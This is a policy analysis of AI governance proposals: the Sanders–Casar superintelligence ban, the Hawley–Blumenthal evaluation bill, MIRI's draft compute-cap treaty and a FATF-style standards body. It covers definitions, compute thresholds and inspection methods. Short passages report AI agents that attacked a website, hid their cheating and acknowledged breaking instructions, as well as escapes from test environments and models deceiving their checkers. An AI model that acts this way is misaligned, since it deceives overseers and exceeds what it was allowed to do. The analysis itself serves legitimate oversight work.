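If the pause has ended and a chartered developer completes its training run as planned, the department must determine whether the finished model is a superintelligence, because it would have to supervise the destruction of one. The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, have described the banned category in two ways. Their summary of 3 September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as AI that someone could easily modify to do so. Their press release of 23 September, reprinted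 in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires the system to exceed human performance "across most domains".

Neither description specifies which humans are meant. For example, the department might test the model in 100 domains, from contract law to organic chemistry, and get the following (invented) results.

| People the model is compared with | Domains in which the model does better | Better in most domains? |
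|---|---|---|
| Average adults | 90 | Yes |
| Average professionals in each field | 60 | Yes |
| The best expert in each field | 20 | No |

The developer has to destroy the model if it is compared with average professionals, but may apply to release it if it is compared with the best experts. Under the earlier wording, the model might be illegal even in the last row, because 20 fields could count as "a broad range". The result also depends on how officials divide up the domains. A model that excels at programming gains one point if they count programming as one domain, but ten if they count ten kinds of programming separately.

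The second part of the definition covers any system able to destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. The 100 tests would reveal little about this ability, and no one can safely test it fully. Officials would have to infer it from smaller tests, such as whether the model can break into secure computers or resist being shut down, and competent experts could disagree about what the same results show.

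Casar told reporters that the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", a third category that may matter sooner than either part of the definition. According to Roll Call, these characteristics include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify the system's own functions. Some existing models may already qualify. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were violating their instructions.

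A strict reading of "deceive humans" could therefore rule out the example model whatever its scores in the 100 domains. It is less clear what would happen to the model after that. Stan describes a system's ability to change its own functions as a warning sign for the department to watch for, and according to the press release, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. That would let a developer remove the capability and keep the model. But the removal may be hard to prove, since a model that can deceive people might also deceive those who check it.

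Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Casar also wants the bill to stop recursive self-improvement. In the press release, he refers to AI developing new AI "instead of humans". Today's models write much of the code for their successors, but people still direct the work, so the bill's effect on this work would depend on how much human involvement the department required.

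These doubts matter more in a criminal law than in a rule about reporting or testing. American courts can strike down a criminal statute that does not make clear what it forbids, and a jury would have to be sure beyond reasonable doubt that a system was a superintelligence before anyone could go to prison. The pause would be much easier to enforce than the permanent ban because it is defined by a number.

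The British Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a private member's bill in September 2026 that would ban any AI able to seriously damage national security by disabling or getting round the human authorities. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes the bill, which the non-profit ControlAI drafted. Its definition avoids the argument over domains and experts because it does not compare AI with people, but officials would still have to judge whether a model had this ability, which is about as hard to test as the second part of the American definition.

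President Trump has made the word "superintelligence" more confusing by ordering federal agencies to call all artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence" (Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*). The order does not apply to statutes, so it would not change the definition in the bill.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill: test first

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had introduced a milder bill a year earlier. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025 would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to a summary by CongressDocket, a site that tracks legislation. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it. The tests would look for risks such as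 loss of control, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a model secretly works against the people in charge of it.

LegisTrack's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* says developers would have to take part and hand over material such as code, training data and model weights, and could not deploy a system without complying. Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* puts the penalty at $1 million or more for each day of violation. It also lists tests, some of them classified, in which evaluators try to break the model's safeguards. The government would plan for extreme cases too, with options as drastic as nationalisation.

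Under this bill, the example run would pass the threshold after 29 days, but the developer could still finish it because the law would apply when the company wanted to deploy the model. The bill would slow training only indirectly, much like Amodei's June plan, and it might not cover a company that used the model only for its own research. The minimum fine is also small for a frontier developer. A full year of violations at the minimum would cost $365 million, less than the roughly $430 million in chip time for the example run, although a court could impose more.

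Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would let companies train while the government gathers evidence for Congress, but Sanders and Casar's would stop the training until the government has rules. If dangerous abilities appear gradually and tests detect them, the first approach loses much less. The second makes more sense if, as MacCarthy and Beier argue, a model can do harm before its release.

### The sponsors' argument

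Sanders compares the AI companies to a driver heading for a cliff, who should brake rather than slow down a little. He argues that the heads of AI companies admit they are losing control of their products, and that it would be irresponsible to let them make those products more advanced. His office points to escapes from testing environments at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. It also says that major AI companies have indicated they would halt or pause if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and argues that none has taken meaningful steps to do so.

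Anthropic has postponed a training run, which partly rebuts that last charge, though Lifland expects the postponement to make little difference. Casar adds that no other industry sets its own limits based on how much risk it is willing to take.

Some people inside the companies agree with them. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go "either extremely right or extremely wrong" and does not want to take the chance. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thinks the current path will most likely end in an existential catastrophe. It is unclear from these statements how many of their colleagues would accept a ban.

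### Objections to a ban

Critics of superintelligence bans often object that no precise line separates very capable AI from superintelligence, an argument summarised in *Superintelligence ban* on Kris Yotam's wiki. As with Amodei's capability thresholds, the problem is worst before training, when there is no model to test. The sponsors partly get round this with the compute threshold and the precursor characteristics, since officials could act on either one long before a model outperformed people at most things. After the pause, though, the department would have to decide which plans might lead to superintelligence without a reliable way to tell. It could refuse every large run, or approve some and risk finding out afterwards that one had produced an illegal model.

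The most common objection in Washington is that the work would move abroad. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, called a moratorium "idiocy" in March, arguing that China would move faster. Amodei gives a similar reason for rejecting a full stop. The pause would last until Congress had funded the new department and the department had hired its scientists and written its rules. By then, the United States could easily have lost its short lead.

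Sanders and Casar would answer by pointing to the export controls and international agreements in their bill. Export controls could slow China while American companies waited, but agreements take time to negotiate, and the pause would start before any were in place. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with President Xi Jinping, including a ban on superintelligence. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, also wants an enforceable deal with China. He praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but declined to endorse the ban, preferring "a more measured approach".

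Other critics worry that the country would lose the benefits of more advanced AI. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank in Washington, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake" (ITIF, 2026). He argues that more capable systems could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and that he too looks forward to medical breakthroughs.

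His reply works for specialised scientific models that stay below the threshold. It is weaker for large general models, which researchers also use, because 10²⁵ operations is a low limit by 2026 standards. Castro's objection therefore applies more strongly to the pause, which would hold back ordinary commercial models with known uses, than to the permanent ban, which would rule out systems whose benefits and dangers are both still speculative. If the department took years to open, the losses from the pause could be large.

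### Public opinion and the next Congress

Americans appear to want stricter rules for AI, but not necessarily a ban. In a Quinnipiac University poll that Hindustan Times cites from Bloomberg, 71% of respondents preferred stricter guardrails and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Someone who wants mandatory testing could favour stricter guardrails and still oppose the Sanders–Casar bill.

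Votes on data centres are an even less direct guide. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that about 45 local measures on data centres were on ballots in November 2026 and about 33 restrictive ones passed. The main complaints were electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

The bill is in committee in both chambers, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, according to Landes. It had little chance of passing while Republicans controlled Congress. The sponsors wanted it to be a top priority if Democrats won both houses in November, which they did. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, has since called for the pause, the federal regulation and the ban.

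Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce theirs, as will Hawley and Blumenthal, whose bill was still in committee in April 2026. Democratic leaders will control which bills get hearings and votes in the new Congress. But most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, and Warner's remark suggests that Democrats themselves would split over a pause. Trump, who told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", could veto any bill that passed, and Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override him.

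The full bill is therefore very unlikely to become law before Trump's term ends in January 2029. A testing programme has better prospects because it has support in both parties. The office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, has published a proposal that includes an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. Such a programme would not stop a training run, but it would give Congress evidence for a later decision to stop one.

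## A treaty body that would license large training runs

The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a full draft of such an agreement in November 2025. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs everywhere and licenses medium-sized ones. They accept that governments are not yet willing to sign such an agreement, and the halt they propose could last for decades.

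### Who decides, and at what size

Any state could join, but an Executive Council would hold the power, and its only members at first would be the United States and China. The council would appoint a Director-General to run a technical body of inspectors and specialists. The council could act only when both members agreed, and either could veto the technical body's decisions. The two could later admit other states to the council or invite them to debates without giving them a vote.

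The rules depend on the size of the run. The costs below are for renting chips, again assuming 40% utilisation and $2 per chip-hour.

| Training run | Rule | Approximate chip cost |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No permission needed | Up to $14,000 |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Permission and monitoring | $14,000 to $1.4 million |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | Over $1.4 million |
| Above 10²³ FLOP, on a model older than the treaty | Banned | Over $140,000 |

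The cap is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the cap by mid-2025. A training run on the cluster of 100,000 H100 chips from the earlier example would need a licence after about four minutes and would exceed the cap after seven hours. People could keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap because nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, and because better algorithms will make future models of the same size more capable. They describe their numbers as best guesses.

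Any further training of a model that predates the treaty counts towards the separate limit for older models, a point that the American bill leaves unclear. The draft defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, but it avoids much of the argument over the term because inspectors would not have to prove that a model could do this. If a developer trains beyond the limits without authorisation, the treaty presumes that it was trying to build superintelligence, even if it exceeded them because it had miscounted its operations.

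### One application

Suppose a French company wants to train a language model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. The formula from the first section gives 3 × 10²³ FLOP, or about nine days on 1,000 H100s, so the company needs permission.

The chips would already be on a register. Each state would have 120 days from the start of the treaty to find every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. The state would report the location, number and connections of the chips and, where possible, their serial numbers, and would update the register at least every 90 days. Companies would still own their chips but would need approval, with 14 days' notice, to move any of them.

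Before training starts, France reports the planned run to the technical body and provides all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China then visit the data centre and check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Both sides must approve the run in writing. Either can refuse or demand changes, and the article on training sets no deadline and does not require either side to give reasons.

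If both approve, the company can begin training and make small changes that the technical body has agreed to in advance. The technical body may ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It may also ask for the finished model.

The run could fail this process even though it is less than a third of the permitted maximum. For example, if the company's engineers want to use a new training algorithm, the inspectors have to refuse until the technical body adds the algorithm to the list. France could use the treaty's dispute procedure, but it has no vote on the council. A run ten times the size would be illegal unless the technical body made an exception. It could do so for uses such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles if neither the United States nor China objected.

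Applicants would also have to show their full training code to representatives of two foreign powers. Inspectors would not be allowed to take away data or storage devices, and the technical body would have to log who sees what, but Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information.

### How inspectors would detect training

Inspectors have to find the chips and then work out what the chips are doing. Very large clusters are hard to hide because they need large buildings and a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find clusters of about 10,000 H100s, which would draw roughly 14 megawatts on the earlier figures. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be hard to find. For smaller sites, governments would have to rely more on sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians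 and whistleblowers.

A cluster that might escape detection could still break the rules. At 40% utilisation, 1,000 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ FLOP cap in 29 days, and 100 would reach it in under ten months. But even 1,000 H100s would need about 25 years to repeat the example run of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Small hidden clusters therefore wouldn't threaten the treaty's purpose until algorithms had become much more efficient.

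On declared chips, inspectors would mainly need to tell training from inference, which the treaty allows for existing models. Power meters can show that a cluster is busy but are a poor guide to what it is computing. Network traffic is more informative, because chips across the whole cluster constantly exchange updates during a large training run, whereas a small group of chips can run a finished model. The technical body could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips, which would make large training runs very slow but affect inference much less. Reinforcement learning is harder to detect this way because the model spends much of its time attempting tasks, which looks like ordinary use.

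Another method is for the operator to declare every job and for inspectors to rerun a sample and compare the results. If a 1,000-chip cluster spent 29 days on an illegal run, about 700 hours would be falsely declared, and inspectors who reran a random 1% of hours would have a 99.9% chance of picking at least one of them. The rerun might not expose the false declaration, however, because chips can give slightly different results for the same job and inspectors would have to tolerate small differences. Rerunning jobs also would not detect undeclared chips.

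Chips could eventually enforce some limits themselves. Aguirre (2025), in *How to not build AGI*, lists features manufacturers could build in, such as a check on the chip's location, a list of the other chips it may connect to, and a meter that stops it after a licensed number of operations. He notes that phones already use similar security hardware. However, phone security mostly has to stop thieves, while these chips would have to resist tampering by a government that owns them and can take them apart.

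In a 2024 study that Scher and colleagues cite, Aarne and colleagues estimated that hardware able to withstand covert tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop, though less secure versions might take months. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress, so they propose starting with on-site inspectors. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged that harmless activity is difficult to distinguish from dangerous activity and that some of the methods may not be feasible. The draft's costly fallback is to switch off any chips that inspectors can't adequately verify.

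Opinions differ on how close a working verification system is. In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) maintain that outsiders can verify and audit constraints on the development of frontier AI. Another article on the same legal website, Just Security, warns that no credible mechanism exists for verifying what companies claim about their training runs. They could both be right if the first is about what is possible and the second about what exists now. Inspectors have used cameras, seals and site visits in nuclear plants for decades, but no two rival states have used the whole set of methods on each other's data centres. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the US government to use its AI dialogue with China to start preparing verification measures.

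### What better algorithms do to a fixed cap

A cap on operations loses its effect as developers learn to do more with each operation. If efficiency improves by a factor *g* every year, a run at the cap after *t* years is worth *g*ᵗ times as much as the same run today. The time until a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches a run of 10²⁶ FLOP with today's methods is therefore:

years = log 100 ÷ log *g*

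| Efficiency gain per year | Years until 10²⁴ FLOP does the work of 10²⁶ | Cap needed after two years to hold capability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 4.2 | 1.1 × 10²³ |
| 6 times | 2.6 | 2.8 × 10²² |
| 9 times | 2.1 | 1.2 × 10²² |
| 16 times | 1.7 | 3.9 × 10²¹ |

Scher and colleagues take the threefold rate, which is the historical trend, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues. The higher rates are assumptions, but progress has sometimes come in large jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2. Progress could also speed up generally. If the pace of algorithmic progress doubled, as METR estimates the pace of Anthropic's overall progress has, a threefold annual gain would become ninefold.

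At 16 times a year, the cap would have to fall within two years to a level that the treaty now allows without permission. Even at the threefold rate, the limit on unregistered chips would have to fall from 16 H100s to less than one after three years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that such monitoring is possible and think it would be wrong anyway.

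The Director-General could lower the cap immediately in an emergency, but only for 30 days. After that, the United States and China would both have to agree to keep it lower. If the cap has to fall every year, they would therefore need a new agreement every year, and either country could refuse if its own companies had just found a better method.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) calls the limits on large runs "a solid start", but the draft treaty would also ban research that makes frontier AI more capable or makes the treaty harder to verify. Scher and colleagues believe only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also watch for unfamiliar methods in licensed runs, since a new algorithm would suggest that someone had been doing forbidden research. The research ban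 is probably the hardest part of the treaty to enforce, because a researcher can work out an idea on paper and try it on a few chips that nobody has to register.

The cap might slow the gains in the table. The historical rate comes from years in which training runs were growing rapidly, and some improvements only show their value in very large runs. Under the cap, researchers couldn't do those runs, and companies would have less reason to pay for the research. But researchers who couldn't use more chips would also have a stronger reason to look for efficiency gains, and they could still run many small experiments below 10²² FLOP. Nobody has tested which effect would be larger.

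AI models that can do research are a more serious problem, because the treaty would let people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that governments need to limit inference as well as training once AI can substantially automate AI development, and they expect limits on inference to be more invasive than anything in the draft. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, so a treaty signed in 2027 might need such limits from the start.

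### What happens after a violation

A government that discovers an illegal run would have to stop and report it, and training could resume only with the technical body's approval. If a state refused to comply, the others would begin with diplomacy and sanctions. In his talk, Scher included destroying infrastructure among the possible responses. Gathering chips in known facilities would make this easier, and the draft also describes switches that would let the council disable chips remotely.

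These measures are more credible against a small country than against the United States or China. Those two would each rely on their own intelligence services to watch the other, and either could leave. Because the treaty does not eliminate chips, a country that left with the example cluster could finish the example run in 90 days. Scher and colleagues recognise that this might give other countries little time to react, but they prefer to keep the chips because people would lose the benefits of existing AI without them.

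### Designs without a common licensing office

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, offers a different plan for the same two countries. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Under its "Plan A", each government would regulate its own companies, and the other governments would verify what those companies were doing. Rodriguez and Cox, who summarise the plan in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, report that about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that states could declare. The first verification hardware would cost less than $10 billion and add perhaps 0.1 to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

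Under Plan A, the French company would apply to a French regulator and would not need approval from American or Chinese inspectors. This would be quicker and would protect French independence, but a lenient regulator could approve a run that other countries considered dangerous. The plan deals more directly with a country that withdraws. Each side could hold switches that destroy the other's newer chips, or each could build its new data centres in a third country, with the Americans building in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese in Canada. Each side could then destroy the other's data centres without attacking its territory.

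Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that being able to check an agreement does not settle who keeps the technological lead or who sets the thresholds. MIRI's draft specifies who sets the thresholds, but both powers hold a veto, so they could repeat the same argument over individual training runs.

Aguirre's plan relies more on the chips. Metered chips would stop once a company had used up its permitted number of operations. He would also let a regulator limit how fast a finished model runs, which MIRI's draft does not try to do for existing models. He would reserve international prohibition mostly for the runaway development of superintelligence, since a developer can escape a national ban by moving. He wants strong institutions to manage the risks of less extreme systems, and individual countries could do much of that. Governments would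 still have to agree on who issues the permissions, because the issuer would have great power over the chips' owners.

OpenAI once favoured an international inspectorate too. In May 2023, Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then the company's chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) for superintelligence. The agency would inspect projects above some threshold of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict how developers deployed their systems. They gave no number for the threshold. UN Secretary-General António Guterres also backed an agency modelled on the IAEA that year, according to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which proposes a moratorium. OpenAI's November 2026 plan instead left the standards to the companies.

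### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Inspectors from the IAEA, founded in 1957, work inside the plants that handle nuclear material. Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, argues that the United Nations should have a similar presence where companies build frontier AI, so that countries without AI laboratories can get the same assurance as those that have them. The IAEA shows that such monitoring can work on a large scale. It has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and 23,000 seals in nuclear facilities, according to figures that Scher and colleagues quote.

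Aguirre compares large amounts of computing power to enriched uranium, because both are scarce, expensive and hard to produce. He thinks chips are easier to control in one respect, since manufacturers can build security features into them. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb stays much the same, while better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability. The IAEA's benchmark for the amount needed for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form. If bombs improved as fast as AI algorithms have, the benchmark would drop to less than one kilogram in three years, and the agency would have to look for ever smaller thefts. A thief can also copy a trained model and leave the original in place.

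The Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 parties and probably kept the number of nuclear states down, but India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons outside it, and North Korea did so after leaving. The nuclear regime has survived these failures, but similar ones would ruin a superintelligence treaty, because Scher and colleagues want to prevent even one superintelligence.

The arms control treaties between Washington and Moscow are a closer precedent in some ways, because they bound two rivals who did not trust each other. In 1974 the two agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, a numerical cap much like the one on FLOP. Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years. Inspectors at a data centre would need much more access than American and Soviet inspectors had at missile factories, where they could monitor the perimeter and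 check vehicles as they left but couldn't go inside.

Critics also object that AI is already part of everyday life. Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* contrasts it with nuclear technology, which governments restricted from the beginning, and recommends aviation as a model because its rules have allowed a global industry to grow. That is a good argument about chatbots and office software, but the treaty would leave most of those alone. It is less persuasive for the largest training runs, which only a few companies can afford. Aviation regulators can also learn from crashes, while MIRI's case for a ban rests on the claim that nobody would get a second chance with superintelligence.

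### Power without an end date

Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, rejects even a national licensing system as "too deep a concentration of power". In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that one agency could understand all the risks of such a general technology, and expects industry and its opponents to put political pressure on the agency. The technical body in MIRI's draft would avoid part of this problem, since above 10²⁴ FLOP it would mostly count operations. But between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, its inspectors would have wide discretion, and they would answer to two governments that most of the world's people can't vote out.

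Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because if companies carry on as they are, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. They would limit the body's powers to a narrow purpose and require transparency. This is a strong reply for readers who expect superintelligence soon, but anyone who thinks it is decades away or impossible will see a definite loss of freedom in exchange for protection from a speculative danger.

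The Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want America to Outsource Its Sovereignty* objects that an international committee could never inspect China, so a slowdown would bind only the United States. Voluntary promises would have this weakness, but MIRI's draft would put American inspectors inside Chinese data centres, and China could not refuse them without breaking the treaty. The objection still applies to secret sites, which China would not declare.

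The restrictions might also outlast the danger. Scher and colleagues would lift them when alignment researchers have a years-long record of success, experts agree that the methods work, and governments have strong controls on misuse and a monitored international project to take over development. They set no test for expert agreement and no deadline for assessing it. Because the council acts by consensus, either power could keep the cap in place by itself. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and its members then extended it indefinitely.

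Arms control treaties can also end too early. The United States left the treaty on missile defences in 2002 and the one on intermediate-range missiles in 2019. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveys earlier agreements and finds it still unclear under what conditions limits on AI should be relaxed. Negotiators could set a date on which the cap would expire unless both powers renewed it. That would stop one country from keeping the restrictions forever, but would also let one country end them by refusing to renew.

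## An international standards body that certifies states

Robert Trager (2026), who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, sees little hope of a binding treaty like MIRI's for now. In *Foreign Affairs* on 3 December, he proposed a standards body that governments could set up within months. It would write safety standards, judge whether each state had put them into law, and ask its members to trade AI technology only with states that had done so. It would not inspect companies, and developers would not need its permission to train models.

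### The 2023 version

The idea goes back to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), which proposed an International AI Organization that would certify states rather than companies. One reason was that foreign inspectors inside a frontier developer might learn its secrets. National regulators would supervise their own companies, and a state too small to build a regulator could ask the organization to do the monitoring. The plan did not cover AI that governments build for their armed forces or intelligence services.

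In one version, a state would earn its certificate by licensing models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, companies that train with large amounts of computing power, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Data centres could not rent chips to unlicensed developers. The example threshold equals the cap in MIRI's draft, but here a national regulator could approve a larger training run.

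Governments often leave it to others to punish a country that breaks an agreement, because punishing it means losing trade. Trager and colleagues suggest making enforcement a condition of certification. Suppose a country earns 10 units a year from AI trade with certified states and 4 from trade with an uncertified one. If enforcement is optional, the country loses 4 by cutting off the uncertified state. If its own certificate depends on enforcement, it can keep the 4 only by giving up the 10. The arrangement could still collapse if a few large markets left.

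### How the Financial Action Task Force works

In 2026, Trager's main model for such a body is the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. G7 leaders created it in 1989 with a short paragraph in a summit declaration. Its membership has grown from 16 to 40, and about 200 jurisdictions have promised to apply its standards. According to Lawfare, it has 65 staff in Paris.

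FATF assessors check whether a country has the right laws and use 11 outcomes to judge whether those laws work. They publish a report and review the country's progress over the next three years, according to Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025). A country with serious weaknesses that agrees to fix them goes on the grey list. A country that doesn't cooperate can go on the black list, and FATF then requires its members to apply tighter checks to transactions with it.

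The grey list carries no formal restrictions, but it puts pressure on countries through banks. A bank that mishandles a risky customer may face billions of dollars in fines and lose the partners it needs to clear dollar payments. Trager says that banks therefore often avoid blacklisted countries altogether, and that grey-listed countries pay more and attract less investment. Julia Morse writes in *The Bankers' Blacklist* that banks in the listed country then lose business abroad and press their own government for new laws.

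### What listing changes

Grey-listing cut banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP, according to the best recent estimate, in Lagarda and Verastegui's *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (2026), an Inter-American Development Bank working paper. For a country that produces $50 billion a quarter, that is a loss of $650 million to $1.3 billion. Leaving the list reversed only 40 to 70% of the effect, probably because banks are slow to rebuild relationships they have ended.

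Earlier results were mixed. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a 2016 study by Collin and colleagues, in which listed countries received 7 to 10% fewer payments but did not consistently send fewer. Balakina and colleagues, using annual data for 126 countries, found no consistent effect on the growth of foreign banks' claims. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024) also reports negative correlations, strongest between 2008 and 2015, but cautions against treating them as proof of impact. Countries are listed because their financial rules are weak, which might deter investors even without a listing. Lagarda and Verastegui partly avoid this problem by looking for a sudden drop on the date FATF publishes its decision.

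It is less certain that financial losses drive governments to act. Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, found that blacklisting lowered GDP per capita in some countries, but concluded that politics did more than economics to spread the laws. Banks in that study did not lose money after news that they were under investigation, which counts against the theory that fear of punishment drives them away from listed countries. Governments may still pass laws because they expect to lose money or dislike the stigma of being listed.

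There is stronger evidence that listing changes laws than that it changes conduct. Morse reports deep improvements in compliance. But Lagarda and Verastegui stress that their results do not show a fall in money laundering, and they cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance. An AI body that copied FATF could therefore lead many countries to pass safety laws but have little effect on what their AI companies do.

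### Planes, ships and models

The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well its 193 members supervise their airlines and publishes the results. If American officials find that a country falls short of the organisation's standards, they can bar that country's airlines from the United States. The International Maritime Organization audits governments in a similar way, and ports can detain or turn away ships from a state that fails. Both organisations also help countries comply. After a 2016 audit of Kyrgyzstan, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its officials.

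Officials can enforce these standards because planes have to land and ships have to dock. Chips and chipmaking machines also cross borders physically, but people can use a model over the internet from almost anywhere. According to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*, the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from two models. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone for 18 days.

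Import bans would be even harder to enforce. The 2023 plan would let states refuse goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, but a customs officer can't tell which model wrote the software in a car. Trager and colleagues accept that controls would have to change to handle software. They also cite a 2022 study by Hoffman and colleagues, which found that most treaties don't achieve their intended effects and that those with trade or finance provisions are the most likely to succeed. That finding supports tying safety standards to trade, though most of the trade covered by the treaties studied was presumably easier to trace than AI.

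### One company under a standard on self-improvement

Under the 2026 plan, states might have to ban models that pose serious biological risks or threaten critical infrastructure, and make developers accept outside monitoring and safety tests. They might also have to ensure that recursive self-improvement happens only under strict supervision and that someone can stop it.

Suppose Britain is a member and a British developer wants its new model to do most of the research on the next one. Parliament first writes the standard into law and gives a regulator power to enforce it. The regulator might choose a 75-day waiting period like Amodei's, which would delay research by 25 days if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, as assumed earlier. If the developer starts before the period ends, the company that rents it chips might notice the activity and report it.

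The standards body deals only with the British government. Its assessors can read the law, which is public, and ask whether the regulator has used its powers. If Britain has no such law or never enforces it, the body can put Britain on a list, but it cannot order the developer to stop.

Companies that rent out computing power would have a role like that of banks under FATF. According to Actualno's *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* (2026), a Bulgarian summary of Trager's article, they would analyse activity on their systems and report violations. Customers might leave a strict provider, but Trager replies that every member would impose the same duty. The arrangement works best when providers are independent of AI developers. Google trains frontier models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself, and Amazon has invested billions in Anthropic, one of its largest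 cloud customers.

### What a listed state would lose

Members could withhold almost everything a developer needs, though some losses would take years to affect training.

| What the state loses | Who could withhold it | When training would slow |
|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Members with large cloud companies | Immediately, for developers that rent abroad |
| Advanced chips | Members that make or export them | When developers need a larger cluster |
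| Memory | South Korea | When chipmakers run out of stock |
| Lithography machines, which print circuits on chips, and their optics | The Netherlands and Germany | When the state needs new chip factories |
| Chipmaking materials | Japan and Taiwan | When factories run out of stock |

The exporters in the table are mostly Trager's examples, and the timings are rough inferences. A developer that already owned the cluster from the earlier example could still complete its 90-day run. But if frontier runs elsewhere kept growing fourfold a year, they would be 16 times as large after two years, and the cluster would need almost four years to complete one. Listing would slow later generations of models far more than the next one.

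States that qualified would get easier access to advanced models, computing power and trade agreements. A country with no frontier developer would give up little by joining and gain real benefits. The body might then keep companies from moving abroad to escape strict national laws such as the Sanders–Casar bill.

### Leverage over the United States and China

The states that most need restraining are the hardest to pressure. The United States has about 75% of the world's AI computing power, China 15% and the EU about 5%, according to The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*. President Trump rejected international regulation of AI at the United Nations in September, according to AFP's *Trump rejects international regulation of AI* (2026). But in November he said that he and Xi had agreed to introduce joint safeguards.

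Trager thinks both countries would probably join, especially if their trading partners did, because membership would make it easier to sell their technology abroad. He would offer each a permanent seat in a core group that decides by consensus. If they stayed out, he would start without them, since their companies would still want customers and supplies in Europe, India, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Gulf. Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr also want middle powers to require safety tests and independent audits for access to their markets, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026).

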